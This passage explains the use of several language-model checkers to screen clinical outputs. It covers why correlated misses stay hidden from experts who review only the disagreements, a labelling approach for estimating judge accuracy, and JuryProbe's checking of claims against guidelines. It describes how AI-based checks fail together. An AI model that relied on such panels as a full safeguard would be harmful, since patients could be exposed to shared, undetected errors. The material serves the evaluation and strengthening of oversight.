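A clinic can also run checkers from several model families and send experts only the cases on which they disagree. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will disagree on 9 of every 100 errors and both miss another 5.5. Experts who review only the disagreements won't see the errors that both checkers missed or be able to tell how many there are.

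Hossain and colleagues suggest having people label a small set of cases first, then using those labels to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. This takes far fewer labels than a full validation, but at a 1% error rate a small random set would contain hardly any errors. The labelled cases would therefore have to include planted errors or errors from a pooled set, and both approaches have weaknesses.

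*JuryProbe* (2026) gives the checkers better evidence instead of adding more checkers. It starts from the finding that panels of models working from memory can all miss the same altered fact. When a panel's approval looks risky, the system has the claim checked against a source. In a clinic, the source could be the national treatment guideline or the list of drugs in stock, neither of which depends on what a model remembers about a dose. A source helps only with claims it covers, so an expert would still have to judge whether the guideline suits the patient.
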